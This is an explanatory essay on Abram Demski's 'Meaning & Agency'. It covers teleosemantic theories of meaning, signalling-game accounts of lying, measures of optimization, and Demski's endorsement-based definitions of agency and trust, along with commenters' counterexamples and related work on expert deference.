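# Abram Demski's "Meaning &amp; Agency": how meaning depends on optimization

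## What makes a signal mean something, according to Demski?

Abram Demski published "Meaning & Agency" on 19 December 2023 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Demski is an alignment researcher who worked for years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. The essay connects two long-standing philosophical questions, what makes a word, a belief or a mark on a map be about something, and what makes a thing an agent. Demski proposes that a symbol means whatever some agent or process has optimized it to represent accurately, and that one agent recognizes another, roughly, by being ready to adopt the other's conclusions on learning them. He offers this as a sketch of a formal theory and points out gaps in it.

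The claim about symbols is a form of teleosemantics (from the Greek *telos*, purpose), the view that a symbol's meaning depends on what the symbol is for. Demski came to it after giving up a rival account that appeals to people who like to think about language in terms of probability.

### The signalling account and its faults

On the signalling account, a signal means whatever a listener can infer from it probabilistically. Philosophers and economists study this with sender–receiver games, in which a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver who sees only the signal guesses the state. If both gain from a correct guess, they tend to settle into a convention, and a sound or flash that used to mean nothing comes to carry information. Much of the model's appeal is that nobody has to intend anything, so it covers fireflies as well as people.

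In *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* (2020), the essay that provoked Demski's criticism, the writer Zack Davis imagines a firefly entering a new patch of forest. The patch holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6, and nothing of interest with probability 1/2. This is a probability distribution, which gives every possibility a number from 0 to 1 so that the numbers add up to 1. At first only mates flash, so a flash makes a mate certain. Then a predatory species evolves the same flash, so a flash no longer guarantees a mate.

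A firefly that sees a flash should now use conditional probability, the probability of one thing given another, to judge what sent it: P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Mates and predators both flash, so the probability of a flash is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. Hence P(mate | flash) = (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3, and P(predator | flash) = 1/3.

Whether the firefly should approach also depends on the stakes. A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent wants it, and the expected value of an act is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. Suppose mating is worth 6, death is worth −9 and flying off is worth 0. Approaching the flash then has an expected value of 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × (−9) = 1. Approaching is therefore better than flying off, even if the firefly knows about the predators, so the predators continue to catch fireflies.

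Davis first tries to define deception within the game. A signal deceives if it benefits the sender and lowers the probability the receiver gives to the true state. This definition works when the mimicry is new, because the predator's flash lowers the victim's probability that a predator is present from 1/6 to 0. Once the prey have adapted, the same flash raises that probability from 1/6 to 1/3. The predator behaves as before but no longer counts as a deceiver, because its flash now moves the victim toward the truth. Some philosophers accept this result, but Demski takes it as a reason to reject the underlying account of meaning. If the flash means what one can infer from it, it means "mate or predator", which is true when a predator sends it, so on the signalling account the predator isn't lying.

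One can patch the definition of deception by looking at the whole probability distribution. A reader of *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* imagined a population of 49% good and truthful people, 49% evil and truthful people, and 2% evil liars. You ask a stranger "Are you good?" and the stranger says yes. The probability of "evil liar" rises from 2% to about 4%, so if the stranger is an evil liar, you have moved toward the truth in Davis's sense. But the probability of "good" rises from 49% to about 96%, and you will act on that. A signalling theorist can therefore still say that the signal misleads. It is harder to say that it is a *lie*, because to single out the 2% as liars, "I am good" must already mean something other than "I am good or an evil liar".

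Demski's other complaint, which applies even to honest speakers, is that the signalling account can't separate what a remark says from what it suggests. Suppose Alice wonders aloud why she never sees Cedrick any more, and Bob replies, "He's married now." Alice may conclude that Cedrick is too busy to visit, or that Bob thinks it improper for a married man to call on a single woman, but Bob said neither. The literal content of his remark, its denotation, is only that Cedrick is married. The rest is connotation, which a listener can infer from the fact that he said it. Bob's words make all of these things more probable, and the signalling account has no way to pick out the one he said. For the same reason, Demski argues, the account blurs "a implies b" into "a, and also b", since people who say the first nearly always believe both.

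Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett's *Propositional content in signals* (2019) had already proposed a solution to the first problem. It separates the contexts in which the sender and receiver of a signal want the same thing from those in which they don't. The signal's literal meaning is the information it carries in the contexts of common interest, and we then apply that meaning in every context. "Wolf" therefore doesn't get its meaning from the boy who cried it, and wouldn't even if most cries of "wolf" were like his. Nor do street vendors with plastic handbags determine what "Louis Vuitton" means, though they may account for most uses of the name. On this account, the predatory firefly's flash means "I am a receptive female of your species", which is false.

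Demski finds this promising but raises two objections. The first is that it may be hard to say what the situation of shared interests would be for a sentence like "our interests are not aligned." This seems the weaker objection. Skyrms and Barrett look to contexts that actually occur, and they point out that single words turn up in many different sentences, so "interests" and "aligned" could get their meanings from sentences used where interests are shared. They also allow that their proposal does not apply where no suitable context exists. The second, stronger objection is that shared interests do not separate denotation from connotation. Even if Alice and Bob are close friends with no conflict of interest, "He's married now" will still suggest many things beyond its literal meaning.

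### Fitting the map to the territory

Demski set out his alternative in a short post, *Teleosemantics!* (2023), ten months before the longer essay. He begins with the familiar comparison of a belief to a map and the world to the territory, which he thinks is good but incomplete. A map means something because people draw it and read it, which they can do only because they have beliefs. If those beliefs are also maps, the comparison doesn't explain who reads them.

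Demski's explanation is that a map is about the land because someone has adjusted the map to fit the land. When a surveyor finds a bridge that is missing from the map, the surveyor redraws the map. Similarly, an honest speaker selects claims that are true rather than altering the world to make the claims true. Correspondence alone can't explain why the map is about the land and not the reverse, because correspondence runs both ways. Mutual information, the standard measure of how much two things reveal about each other, is symmetric, so an accurate map reduces your uncertainty about the land exactly as much as the land reduces your uncertainty about the map.

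Demski also considers the idea that a map is about whatever it fits best. A blindfolded person in Paris who believes they are in London may have a detailed picture of the streets around them that is entirely wrong, yet it is still a picture of their surroundings. A defender of best fit can reply that years of earlier, accurate beliefs determine the interpretation. Demski doubts that the earlier beliefs must always outweigh the mistaken ones, and he dislikes making the meaning of one part of the map depend on every other part. On the teleosemantic view, a symbol's meaning depends on what the process behind it was optimizing it to reflect, and that process can fail without its goal changing.

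Philosophers had worked out the core of this idea decades earlier, and Ruth Millikan and David Papineau both published versions in 1984. The central problem was how to account for error, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. Suppose a mental representation stood for whatever causes it. If you mistook crumpled paper blowing down the street for a cat, the paper would have caused your CAT representation. CAT would then stand for cats *or* crumpled paper, and you would have made no mistake. The firefly's flash that means "mate or predator" has the same defect. Biological functions offer a solution, because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. A diseased pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, because natural selection favored such glands for doing so.

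Millikan applied this to signals by looking at the creatures that use them. A beaver slaps the water with its tail, and the beavers nearby dive for cover. The splash means danger because diving helped ancestral beavers survive only when there was danger. By the same reasoning, when something small and dark moves past a frog, the signal from the frog's eye means frog food. Karen Neander, another philosopher in this tradition, objected that such contents fit badly with the science of vision, according to which an animal represents a hidden property like being food only after representing visible ones. Philosophers in this tradition therefore agree that a signal's function fixes its content, but not on which content that is.

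Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) gives an example that bears on the signalling account. Vervet monkeys have an alarm call for eagles, and other monkeys look up when they hear it. Suppose the monkeys are so jumpy that clouds and airplanes set off the great majority of the calls. Going by probability, the call is then mostly evidence of a cloud. Papineau holds that it still means "eagle", because looking up benefits the monkeys only when an eagle is there.

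Demski's version differs from these by making accuracy part of a representation's job. For Papineau, the job is to guide behavior, and a representation's truth condition is the condition under which that behavior succeeds. Demski's version suits assertion and argument, where people often care whether a claim is true without having a particular action in mind. It also leaves him with more to explain. A string of symbols is accurate only under some reading, and Demski speaks of accuracy under "a specific intended reading", so the process that produces the symbols has to determine which reading that is.

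### Speakers and their communities

In the simplest cases, the theory correctly separates denotation from connotation. Suppose someone tells you your hair is a mess just because they tend to remark on what they see. They chose the words to match your hair, so the words mean that your hair is a mess. You may also infer that the speaker dislikes you, or feels close enough to tease you. Those inferences may be sound, but they are connotations because the speaker didn't choose the words to make them accurate.

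A more socially skilled speaker is a problem for this account, because they foresee what you will infer and choose their words accordingly, so they are aiming at the connotation too. Demski admits this in *Teleosemantics!* and gives up on finding a single meaning for an utterance. He instead distinguishes the information one can extract from it, the belief the speaker wants to produce, the information the speaker is trying to represent, and the meaning the words have in the wider community.

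The account of literal meaning relies mostly on the last of these. Suppose one speaker in five who says "infer" means "imply". Judged by probability alone, "infer" would then carry a one-fifth share of the meaning of "imply". But speakers correct each other, write dictionaries and publish lists of common mistakes to keep the two words distinct. Because the community works against the confusion, it isn't part of what the community means by "infer". Demski even calls a linguistic community a sort of "super-agent", because its members pool their interest in having accurate beliefs and police the words they share, sometimes pedantically.

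A commenter on Demski's earlier criticism of signalling proposed a reason why a community would police only part of what a word suggests. We hold people responsible for their assertions, but we cannot hold them responsible for everything a listener might infer, because they would then have too few sentences left to describe the world with. So we enforce only some of a word's associations, and those make up its literal meaning. Demski called these good points. The proposal fits his later theory well and supplies a mechanism that the theory otherwise lacks.

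Different communities can maintain different senses of the same word, as scientists and everyday speakers do with "theory", and it is a mistake to ask which sense is the real one. Demski concludes that a meaning always belongs to some particular agent or optimization process. An utterance can therefore mean one thing for its speaker and something else for English speakers at large.

The answers differ most when the speaker is lying. Suppose a man with no money says, "I am very wealthy." Demski denies that the man means he is very wealthy, even though that is what the man is trying to get across, and acknowledges that his technical theory departs from common sense here. The liar picks his words for their effect on the audience and not for their accuracy, so his own efforts give them no meaning. The words have a meaning only because English speakers in general maintain one, and in that sense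 they are false.

This is odd, but it classifies the lie correctly and distinguishes lying from other ways to mislead. A car dealer who mentions the new tires and keeps quiet about the gearbox intends to deceive, just as a liar does, but the dealer's words are true in the sense the community maintains. Demski notes that defining lying as the intent to mislead fails to distinguish the two. His view has a weakness when no community maintains a signal's meaning. If someone invents a sign purely to trick a stranger, no process has optimized that sign for accuracy, so it seems to follow from Demski's view that the sign means nothing and cannot be false.

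A wider worry is that people usually speak to bring something about, and if all speech aims at consequences, then perhaps no speaker ever means anything in Demski's sense. Demski replies in *Teleosemantics!* that a person with further goals can still adopt accuracy as a stable subgoal, just as someone who wants to get somewhere can still care about reading the road signs correctly. He adds that he would like a more detailed picture of how this works.

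### Can signalling models make room for lies after all?

A commenter on "Meaning & Agency" thought Demski had treated the signalling tradition too hastily. The commenter argued that lying seems impossible only because of an assumption of common knowledge: every player is fully rational, everyone knows the available moves and what each player wants, and everyone knows that everyone knows it. Relaxing that assumption makes lying possible again.

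The economist Vincent Crawford has built models of this kind. *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (Crawford 2003) starts from D-Day, when the Allies feinted at Calais, partly with a fake army in the Thames Estuary, and landed in Normandy. The trick should have been pointless between fully rational enemies. Crawford explains why in *Deceived while Rational* (2019). If the Germans could learn anything from the message, they would use it against the Allies, so the Allies would do better to send an uninformative message, which the Germans would ignore. Crawford instead assumes that many people reason only a step or two ahead, and that they begin by taking a message at face value.

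Experiments support him. In one by Joseph Wang, Michael Spezio and Colin Camerer, which Crawford describes, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported a number to a receiver, who then chose one. The receiver did best by matching the true number. In the version with the sharpest conflict, the sender wanted the receiver to choose a number two above the true one. In equilibrium, where each player's strategy is the best reply to the other's, the reports should have carried no information and receivers should have picked 3 every time. Senders did exaggerate, but their reports still rose with the true number, and receivers trusted the reports more than was in their own interest.

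The commenter is right that game theorists can describe lies, but their models take literal meaning as given, which leaves open whether they rescue the signalling account of *meaning*. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie as a message whose accepted meaning excludes the true state, whatever effect it has on the audience, and shows that lies can occur even in equilibrium. But Sobel stipulates the accepted meanings at the outset, and Crawford's unsophisticated players also start from a given literal meaning. Sobel also proves that when messages don't directly affect payoffs, one can relabel the messages in an informative equilibrium so that every sender is lying while the receiver learns exactly as much as before. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a message means what one can infer from it.

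Demski proposes that a signal gets its meaning from being optimized for accuracy. Millikan and Papineau can explain the equivalent step in their theories by pointing to natural selection or learning. Demski wants the same idea to cover dictionaries, corrections in conversation and a single person choosing words with care, so he has to say what these share that a chance correlation lacks. Without a definition of "optimized", the theory gives no way to distinguish a map from a stain that happens to match the coastline. His definition depends on when an observer would endorse another agent's conclusions, which makes optimization something that one agent sees in another.

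## How does one agent recognise another as an agent?

Demski starts from an example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the institute where Demski worked. A friend is driving Yudkowsky to the airport in a city he doesn't know. Yudkowsky can't predict which way the friend will go at each intersection, but he is confident that they will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another part of the city and had to make different turns, because he knows that the friend wants him to catch his flight and can plan a route.

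### Measuring against a baseline

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky quantifies this idea. He ranks the possible outcomes by how much the agent wants them, then finds the probability that an outcome at least as good as the actual one would have occurred without optimization. The optimization power, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of 1 divided by that probability. Suppose the drive passes ten intersections with two exits each, and only one of the 1,024 possible routes reaches the airport in time. A driver who turned at random would take that route with probability 1/1,024, so the friend has exerted log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of optimization power.

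The problem is the baseline, the probabilities "without any optimization", because Yudkowsky doesn't believe that his friend turns at random. He gives the car a probability of, say, 0.99 of reaching the airport, and log₂ (1/0.99) is only about 0.01 bits. The more he trusts the driver, the less optimization he would find. To get his ten bits, he has to remove the friend's skill from his model of the world while leaving the streets and the car as they are. Demski objects that this requires already knowing which part of the model is the agent, so the measure can be used to check how powerful a known agent is but not to find one.

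A commenter on "Meaning & Agency" saw no problem with the removal, since we do something similar when we admire a friend's competence by imagining a typical person in the friend's place. Demski agreed that people often manage this, but doubted that anyone could express it mathematically without first having a way to detect agents. The baseline is less of a problem when you measure your own actions, because you already know which actions are yours. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, uses what you would expect to happen if you did nothing as its default.

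Demski's replacement uses what Alice, the observer, actually believes, so it needs no invented baseline. With it, Demski wants to formalize what it means for Alice to take the intentional stance toward Bob. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who summarized it in *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988). Taking the intentional stance toward something means crediting it with beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do what would be rational given them. Anything you can predict this way is an intentional system, "whatever its innards".

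### From endorsing beliefs to endorsing choices

Write P1 for Alice's probabilities and P2 for Bob's, and let X be an event, such as a coin landing heads. Alice *belief-endorses* Bob about X if, for every probability p that Bob might hold,

P1(X | "P2(X) = p") = p.

In words, if Alice supposes that Bob's probability for X is p, then her own probability for X, on that supposition, is also p.

Suppose someone flips a fair coin and only Bob glimpses how it lands. He honestly reports a probability of 0.95 for heads. If Alice thinks his glimpses are right 95% of the time, her conditional probability of heads is (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95. She adopts Bob's number, and by symmetry she would adopt 0.05 if he reported that, so she endorses him. If she thinks his glimpses are right only 80% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.8. She still learns from his report, but she corrects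 it instead of adopting it, so she doesn't endorse him.

Alice can endorse Bob without thinking him infallible, and he need not endorse her in return. For example, Bob keeps his probability at 0.95 when he hears that Alice's is 0.5. A commenter found it easier to picture endorsement as symmetrical, with the two probabilities equal. Demski replied that the asymmetry matters because we could never improve if we could endorse only those who already share our opinions. He also distinguishes endorsement from deference, his term for how Alice would actually change her mind on hearing from Bob. The two can differ because people don't always update as they planned to. Demski defines endorsement in terms of Alice's present conditional probabilities because she can examine them even if she never hears from Bob.

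The next definition replaces the event with a quantity V, such as tomorrow's rainfall, and the probabilities with expected values:

E1(V | "E2(V) = x") = x.

If Alice supposes that Bob expects 12 millimeters of rain, she expects 12 millimeters too. This is *expectation endorsement*, and it includes belief endorsement as a special case, because the probability of X is the expected value of a variable that is 1 if X happens and 0 if it doesn't.

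Alice needs to know what Bob would choose, though, and she can't work that out from his expectations alone. Suppose a prize is behind one of three doors, and Bob's expected value for the door number is 2. He may be sure that the prize is behind door 2. He may think all three doors are equally likely, since (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 is also 2. Or he may know that it is behind door 1 or door 3, with equal chances, in which case he wouldn't pick door 2.

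Demski therefore introduces a choice function C, a procedure that returns one option from a set A, given someone's beliefs and goal. Alice *selection-endorses* Bob as pursuing a goal U2 if

C1(A | "C2(A) = a") = a.

C1 chooses using Alice's beliefs and C2 using Bob's, but both use Bob's utility function, U2. If Alice were pursuing Bob's goal and knew what he had picked, she would pick the same thing. She doesn't have to share his goal, just as a shopkeeper can see that a burglar chose the best window to break in through without wanting the burglary to succeed.

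In an earlier version of the essay, Alice took the option with the highest expected utility, which assumed she could compute without limit. An Alice who could calculate every game of chess to its end would never need Bob's advice, and would endorse only perfect players. With a choice function, Alice's search can be limited, so Bob's move can be better than the one she would have found.

In selection endorsement, an option's value depends only on the option. If Bob is looking for a large prime number, the weather doesn't affect whether his answer is prime. *Control endorsement* has the same formula, but U2 also depends on the state of the wider world. For a thermostat, "on" is a good choice in a cold house but not in a hot one. Demski drew this distinction in *Selection vs Control* (2019), where a typical selection process tries many candidates and throws out the bad ones, while a typical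 controller, such as a heat-seeking missile, gets only one path through the world.

One can describe the same thermostat as a controller or as a selector. As a controller, it aims for a steady temperature throughout the house and acts on an estimate of the current temperature. As a selector, it picks the better of two switch positions, but the rule for "better" must already contain that estimate. The selection view therefore makes beliefs part of the goal. Demski expects the control view to be simpler for anything that controls well. He identifies control endorsement with the intentional stance, so if Alice control-endorses Bob, she sees him as an agent.

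Belief endorsement is a special case of control endorsement, in which the options are probabilities and the goal is accuracy. A proper scoring rule measures accuracy so that you expect the best score by reporting your true probability. One such rule penalises a reported probability p of heads by (1 − p)² if the coin lands heads and p² if it lands tails. The Alice who believes 0.8 after hearing Bob's 0.95 expects a penalty of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 if she reports 0.8, and 0.8 × 0.0025 + 0.2 × 0.9025 = 0.1825 if she copies Bob, so she doesn't copy him.

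Demski uses this to define "optimized for accuracy", a concept his teleosemantics relies on. Alice sees a representation as being about X if she would adopt it as her own when trying to be accurate about X. For example, she would copy a surveyor's coastline onto her own map, but not a stain, unless she had reason to think the stain followed the coast.

### What are the quotation marks doing?

Alice assigns probabilities to events in her world, such as a needle pointing to 7 or a man saying "ninety-five percent". Bob's probability distribution is a mathematical object, so something has to determine which events count as Bob believing X with probability p. The quotation marks in the formulas stand for that translation. Demski notes that Bob's state is at first just another variable to Alice, and that reading it as a belief is an extra step. A commenter thought it right to place Bob inside Alice's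 world but called it the hard part, and Demski agreed. He compared the quotation marks to Gödel's encoding, which represents statements about arithmetic as numbers so that arithmetic can express them, but he doesn't specify how to encode Bob's beliefs.

The difficulty belongs to the larger project of *Embedded Agency*, a series of essays in which Scott Garrabrant and Demski examined what goes wrong when theorists treat an agent as separate from its environment, although both are made of the same material. If Bob is part of the world, his beliefs are physical states, and nothing marks those states as beliefs.

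A case that Demski doesn't discuss suggests that endorsement depends on how we translate signs into beliefs. Suppose Alice's probability of a drought in a given year is 0.8 if a certain tree's ring for that year is narrow, and 0.1 if it is wide. If we translate a narrow ring as "drought, 0.8" and a wide one as "drought, 0.1", then Alice arrives at whichever probability she supposes the tree "believes". She therefore belief-endorses the tree, though nothing optimized its rings to record the weather. She also endorses the unreliable Bob if we translate his "0.95" as 0.8 and his "0.05" as 0.2. If Alice may use any translation she likes, a sign once again means whatever she can infer from it, which is the signalling account Demski set out to replace.

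The choice of goal is just as open. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, proved that for any deterministic behavior, one can imagine an environment and a goal for which exactly that behavior is best. One can always suppose the system believes it would have no hope of success if it acted any other way. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether behavior could distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle. McGregor and colleagues can accept this because they treat the intentional stance as optional, but they consider the lack of any way to rank the interpretations a crucial gap. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, and that one can measure only how well a formal model fits a system. Demski could accept that, since his definition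 is relative to Alice, but he would still want Alice to be able to tell a surveyor from a tree.

Demski suggests that an interpretation of something as an optimizer is better when it uses a simpler utility function. This doesn't exclude the tree on its own, because "be accurate about droughts" is as simple a goal for a tree as for a meteorologist. The tree qualified because of how it was translated, so the translation would have to be simple too. This requirement seems promising, because one rule for reading English numerals covers whatever Bob says on any subject, while translating the tree requires a table that Alice fills in from her own probabilities.

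In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposes a similar test, in which describing something as a mind is useful only if stating what it wants and how powerful it is shortens your total description of what you observe. If a coin always lands heads, you gain nothing by adding that it wants to. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett discusses an animal that seeks food in many different ways. Describing its goal shows what these behaviours have in common, which a physiological description would leave out. Narrow rings already have a single physical explanation, so talk of belief adds nothing to it.

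Simplicity is an unreliable test, however. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argued that when we split a person's behavior into what the person wants and how the person plans, the simplest splits include absurd ones, such as a person whose only desire is to do exactly what they do. Another split, on which the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and plans against their own wants, is hardly more complex than the sensible one. Some natural signs also have very simple codes. We can work out the sun's position from a rock's shadow with elementary geometry, much as we can read a temperature from a column of mercury with a printed scale, but only the thermometer is accurate because someone was trying to make it accurate.

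One could instead constrain the translation over time. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, require that when a system takes in new data, its next state must translate into the belief obtained by conditioning its previous belief on that data. This rules out some translations, but a machine that only counts two kinds of event can still pass, because one can read it as learning the bias of a coin. A system can also have several consistent readings, and we can't choose between them by looking at its internal dynamics. That limits what to expect from *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026), which proposes to look for agency in a system's mechanisms because inferring it from outward behavior is circular.

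Virgo and colleagues leave open that a wider context might settle which reading is right, for instance if a designer intended one or evolution selected for it. Millikan and Papineau could give that answer, but Demski can't simply do the same, because he uses endorsement to explain what it means to design or select for something.

### Agents weaker than Alice

Even with the translation settled, Alice won't endorse choices that she could improve on. One commenter pointed out that a strong chess player wouldn't endorse a weaker player's moves, even if a third person would. Another said that children are clearly agents, although the commenter does everything more competently. Yudkowsky had noticed the same effect in his own measure, since humans give little credit to a solution they find obvious, however hard a chimpanzee would find it.

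Demski replied that children often do count, because they pursue their own goals in ways that surprise him. When they don't count, Alice can judge from a more limited point of view, with less time, memory or data. For example, a chess master with one second to think might well copy the move of an amateur who took ten minutes. Another commenter added that the result depends on how finely one divides the actions. A child may struggle to pick something up, but an adult who had to choose every joint angle or muscle force would probably do worse.

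One such limited viewpoint is Alice's prior, the probabilities she had before seeing certain evidence. Suppose Alice and a child have both seen a toy in the cupboard. Given what Alice knows now, she learns nothing from the child's choice, and she would look in the cupboard even if the child went to the drawer. If she used only her prior, she would follow the child. An updateless agent keeps following the policy that looked best by its prior, even after it has learned more. Demski thinks Alice will see more agency in an updateless Bob, because she judges him by the expectations in P1. He concludes that she should probably be updateless herself and use her prior as P1.

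The reply works for children and amateurs, but it makes the tree harder to exclude. The less Alice knows, the more she can learn from rings and shadows, and the more of them she will endorse. If she can lower her viewpoint at will, Demski has even more need to limit translation.

### Optimization without beliefs

The commenter who brought up children also thought that Demski had analyzed only one kind of optimization. You can predict that erosion will wear a mountain down while knowing very little about the chemistry of rocks, just as you can predict your arrival at the airport, but a mountain has no beliefs or plans. The commenter defined optimization as any tendency of a system to move up some ordering of its states, and applied endorsement to the optimizers that have beliefs and take actions. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* had made a similar point about a pinball, which takes an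 unpredictable path to a predictable hole, and asked whether gravity was really so intelligent. Another reader answered that gravity never carries water over a small rise to reach a long drop on the other side.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) allows for such cases. Flint calls a physical system an optimizing system if it tends to move from a wide range of starting states toward a small set of target states, even when something disturbs it on the way. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley qualifies, but only weakly, because a barrier will stop it. If the system also includes a robot whose job is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. A program that finds the square root of two by repeated correction also qualifies, because it will still arrive at 1.414 if someone overwrites its estimate halfway through. Flint considers the system as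 a whole and doesn't need to separate the optimizer from what it optimizes.

Demski grants that Flint's definition also avoids the artificial baseline, but objects that it suits a lasting goal, such as being president, better than a goal like becoming president in 2030. He is also suspicious of relying on disturbances that may never happen. Yet those disturbances would help distinguish a tree ring from a map. If you erase a bridge from a map while the surveyor is still at work, the surveyor will draw it again, but nothing restores a shaved tree ring to a width that fits the rainfall. A theory of meaning could use endorsement to identify what a representation is about and robustness to show that some process keeps it accurate.

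Demski expects his definition to be more useful for AI alignment than Flint's, though he admits he has no well-articulated argument for this. One of his reasons is that Flint's account covers optimizers that are good at their job, while endorsement comes closer to describing when an observer trusts an optimizer. Trust requires more than the control endorsement a shopkeeper might give a burglar. For Alice to trust Bob, she has to endorse his choices as judged by her own utility function, which Demski calls "absolute" endorsement.

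## Is endorsement the right test of trust?

Endorsement is all or nothing, because Alice either would adopt Bob's conclusion or wouldn't. Yudkowsky's measure of optimization in bits at least allowed for degrees, so Demski looked for a way to recover them.

### Ranking the people Alice endorses

Suppose Alice endorses both Bob and Carol. When she hears what both of them chose, she goes with Carol. She still endorses Carol after learning Bob's decision, but she stops endorsing Bob after learning Carol's, so she evidently trusts Carol more. Demski calls this *conditional endorsement*. If C2 stands for Bob's choice and C3 for Carol's, Alice endorses Carol given Bob if, whatever the two of them pick,

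C1(A | "C3(A) = c" and "C2(A) = b") = c.

Alice could put her sources at least partly in order by comparing them two at a time. An order has to be transitive, which means that if Carol ranks above Bob and Bob above Dave, Carol ranks above Dave. Demski expected the comparisons to be transitive but said he hadn't checked.

A commenter showed that it doesn't hold, using an example in which Alice has to guess whether a fair coin landed 0 or 1. Y looks at the coin and gives the wrong answer 1 time in 4. Z also looks and, independently of Y, gives the wrong answer 1 time in 100. X answers 1 when Z is wrong and 0 otherwise.

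X's play is no evidence about the coin, so Alice follows Y whatever X does. If Y and Z disagree, then either Z is right and Y wrong, with probability 0.99 × 0.25 = 0.2475, or the reverse, with probability 0.01 × 0.75 = 0.0075. The odds favor Z by 33 to 1, so Alice follows Z. She therefore ranks Z above Y and Y above X. But she doesn't rank Z above X, because if she hears both and X plays 1, she knows that Z has failed and does the opposite of what Z did.

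The commenter also gave a version for probabilities. Y and Z are now each wrong 1 time in 4, and Y reports 0.75 or 0.25 for heads. A pooled expert, W, reports 0.9 if Y and Z both point to heads, 0.1 if both point to tails, and 0.5 if they disagree. (The comment has 15/16 instead of 0.9, but when two such sources agree, they are right with probability 0.5625 / (0.5625 + 0.0625) = 0.9.) Alice follows W given Y, and Y given X. Yet if W reports 0.9 and X reveals that Z failed, then Y failed too, so Alice is certain of tails.

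Demski accepted the counterexample and wondered whether some other measure of relative endorsement would be transitive. The commenter suggested forbidding the experts to carry information about each other, which probably means requiring them to be independent, but thought this sounded too strong. Independence does make endorsement transitive for guesses about a coin. If the errors are independent, Alice always sides with whichever source errs less often, and error rates are transitive. For probabilities, independence works only because Alice then endorses almost no source over another. If two independent sources each report 0.75, Alice ends up at 0.9, so she endorses neither given the other. She can keep endorsing Carol's exact number after hearing Bob's only if Carol's number already reflects whatever Bob knows. The commenter also suggested asking whether Alice treats what a source adds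 as the best information available, after allowing for everything else she has learned about that source, but nobody in the discussion worked this out.

### Experts who doubt themselves

Belief endorsement has the same form as an existing philosophical principle, Bas van Fraassen's Reflection. Under Reflection, if you suppose your future self will have probability p for something, your probability for it now, on that supposition, should also be p. In Demski's terms, you should belief-endorse your future self. Demski thinks this is sometimes bad advice. If Alice plans to get drunk tonight, and supposes that at midnight she will be 95% sure she can drive home safely, she shouldn't be 95% sure of it now on that supposition. Demski wants to study belief endorsement wherever it occurs, whereas van Fraassen's principle requires it in particular cases.

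Endorsing someone is also different from deferring to them in Demski's sense. If Alice knows that a salesman could talk her into anything, she would defer to him without endorsing him. Philosophers mostly use "deference" more broadly, for whatever relation your opinions ought to have to an expert's.

In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) take up that broader question and argue that Reflection is too strict even for sober experts. The problem is with *modest* experts, who aren't certain that they are the expert. Suppose Alice wants to follow the best judge of some matter, who is either Bob or Carol. Bob gives a probability of 0.8 to his being the best judge. If Alice supposes that he is, the laws of probability require her to be certain of it, but Reflection requires her to adopt his 0.8. She can't do both, so she can't reflect a modest expert, yet people clearly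 can rely on experts who have doubts about themselves.

A popular repair, New Reflection, tells Alice to adopt the opinions the expert would have after learning what the expert's own opinions are. Dorst and colleagues show that this is too lax. Suppose the world is in one of two states, which Alice thinks equally likely, and in each state the expert gives a probability of 0.8 to the wrong one. Alice and the expert could each work out the actual state by learning the expert's opinions, so New Reflection is satisfied, even though the expert would lose every even-odds bet on which state is actual.

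They propose that Alice defers to an expert when she would rather have any decision made with the expert's probabilities than with her own. The decisions still serve Alice's goals, and only the beliefs change hands. They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call *Total Trust*: for every quantity V and every threshold t,

E1(V | "E2(V) ≥ t") ≥ t.

If Alice learns that the expert's estimate is at least t, her own estimate should also be at least t, but it needn't equal the expert's. There is also a proof that Alice totally trusts an expert exactly when she expects the expert's estimates to be at least as accurate as hers on every reasonable measure of accuracy.

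A commenter on Demski's essay told him that Total Trust was the notion he wanted. The argument from modesty doesn't quite establish that, because Demski has Alice endorse Bob about a particular topic, so she can adopt his probability of rain and ignore his opinion of himself. But Total Trust also differs from endorsement when the expert has no self-doubt, provided that Alice relies on the expert only for certain questions.

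### Trusting a forecaster without copying him

*Local Trust*, a later post based on the same paper, has a good example. Suppose Bob is a weather forecaster who gives one of four probabilities of rain. Alice believes the following about him.

| Bob's forecast | How often he gives it | How often rain follows |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1/15 | 100% |
| 75% | 1/3 | 70% |
| 25% | 2/5 | 25% |
| 0% | 1/5 | 0% |

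Before hearing Bob, Alice's probability of rain is 1/15 + 1/3 × 0.7 + 2/5 × 0.25 = 0.4. If she learns that he said exactly 75%, her probability becomes 0.7, so she doesn't endorse him. If she learns only that he said *at least* 75%, her probability is (1/15 + 0.7/3) / (1/15 + 1/3) = 0.75, because the rare days when he is certain of rain make up for his overconfidence when he says 75%. The other thresholds also meet the condition for total trust, as do the matching "at most" conditions, which are needed when the trust covers only some questions, so Alice totally trusts Bob about rain.

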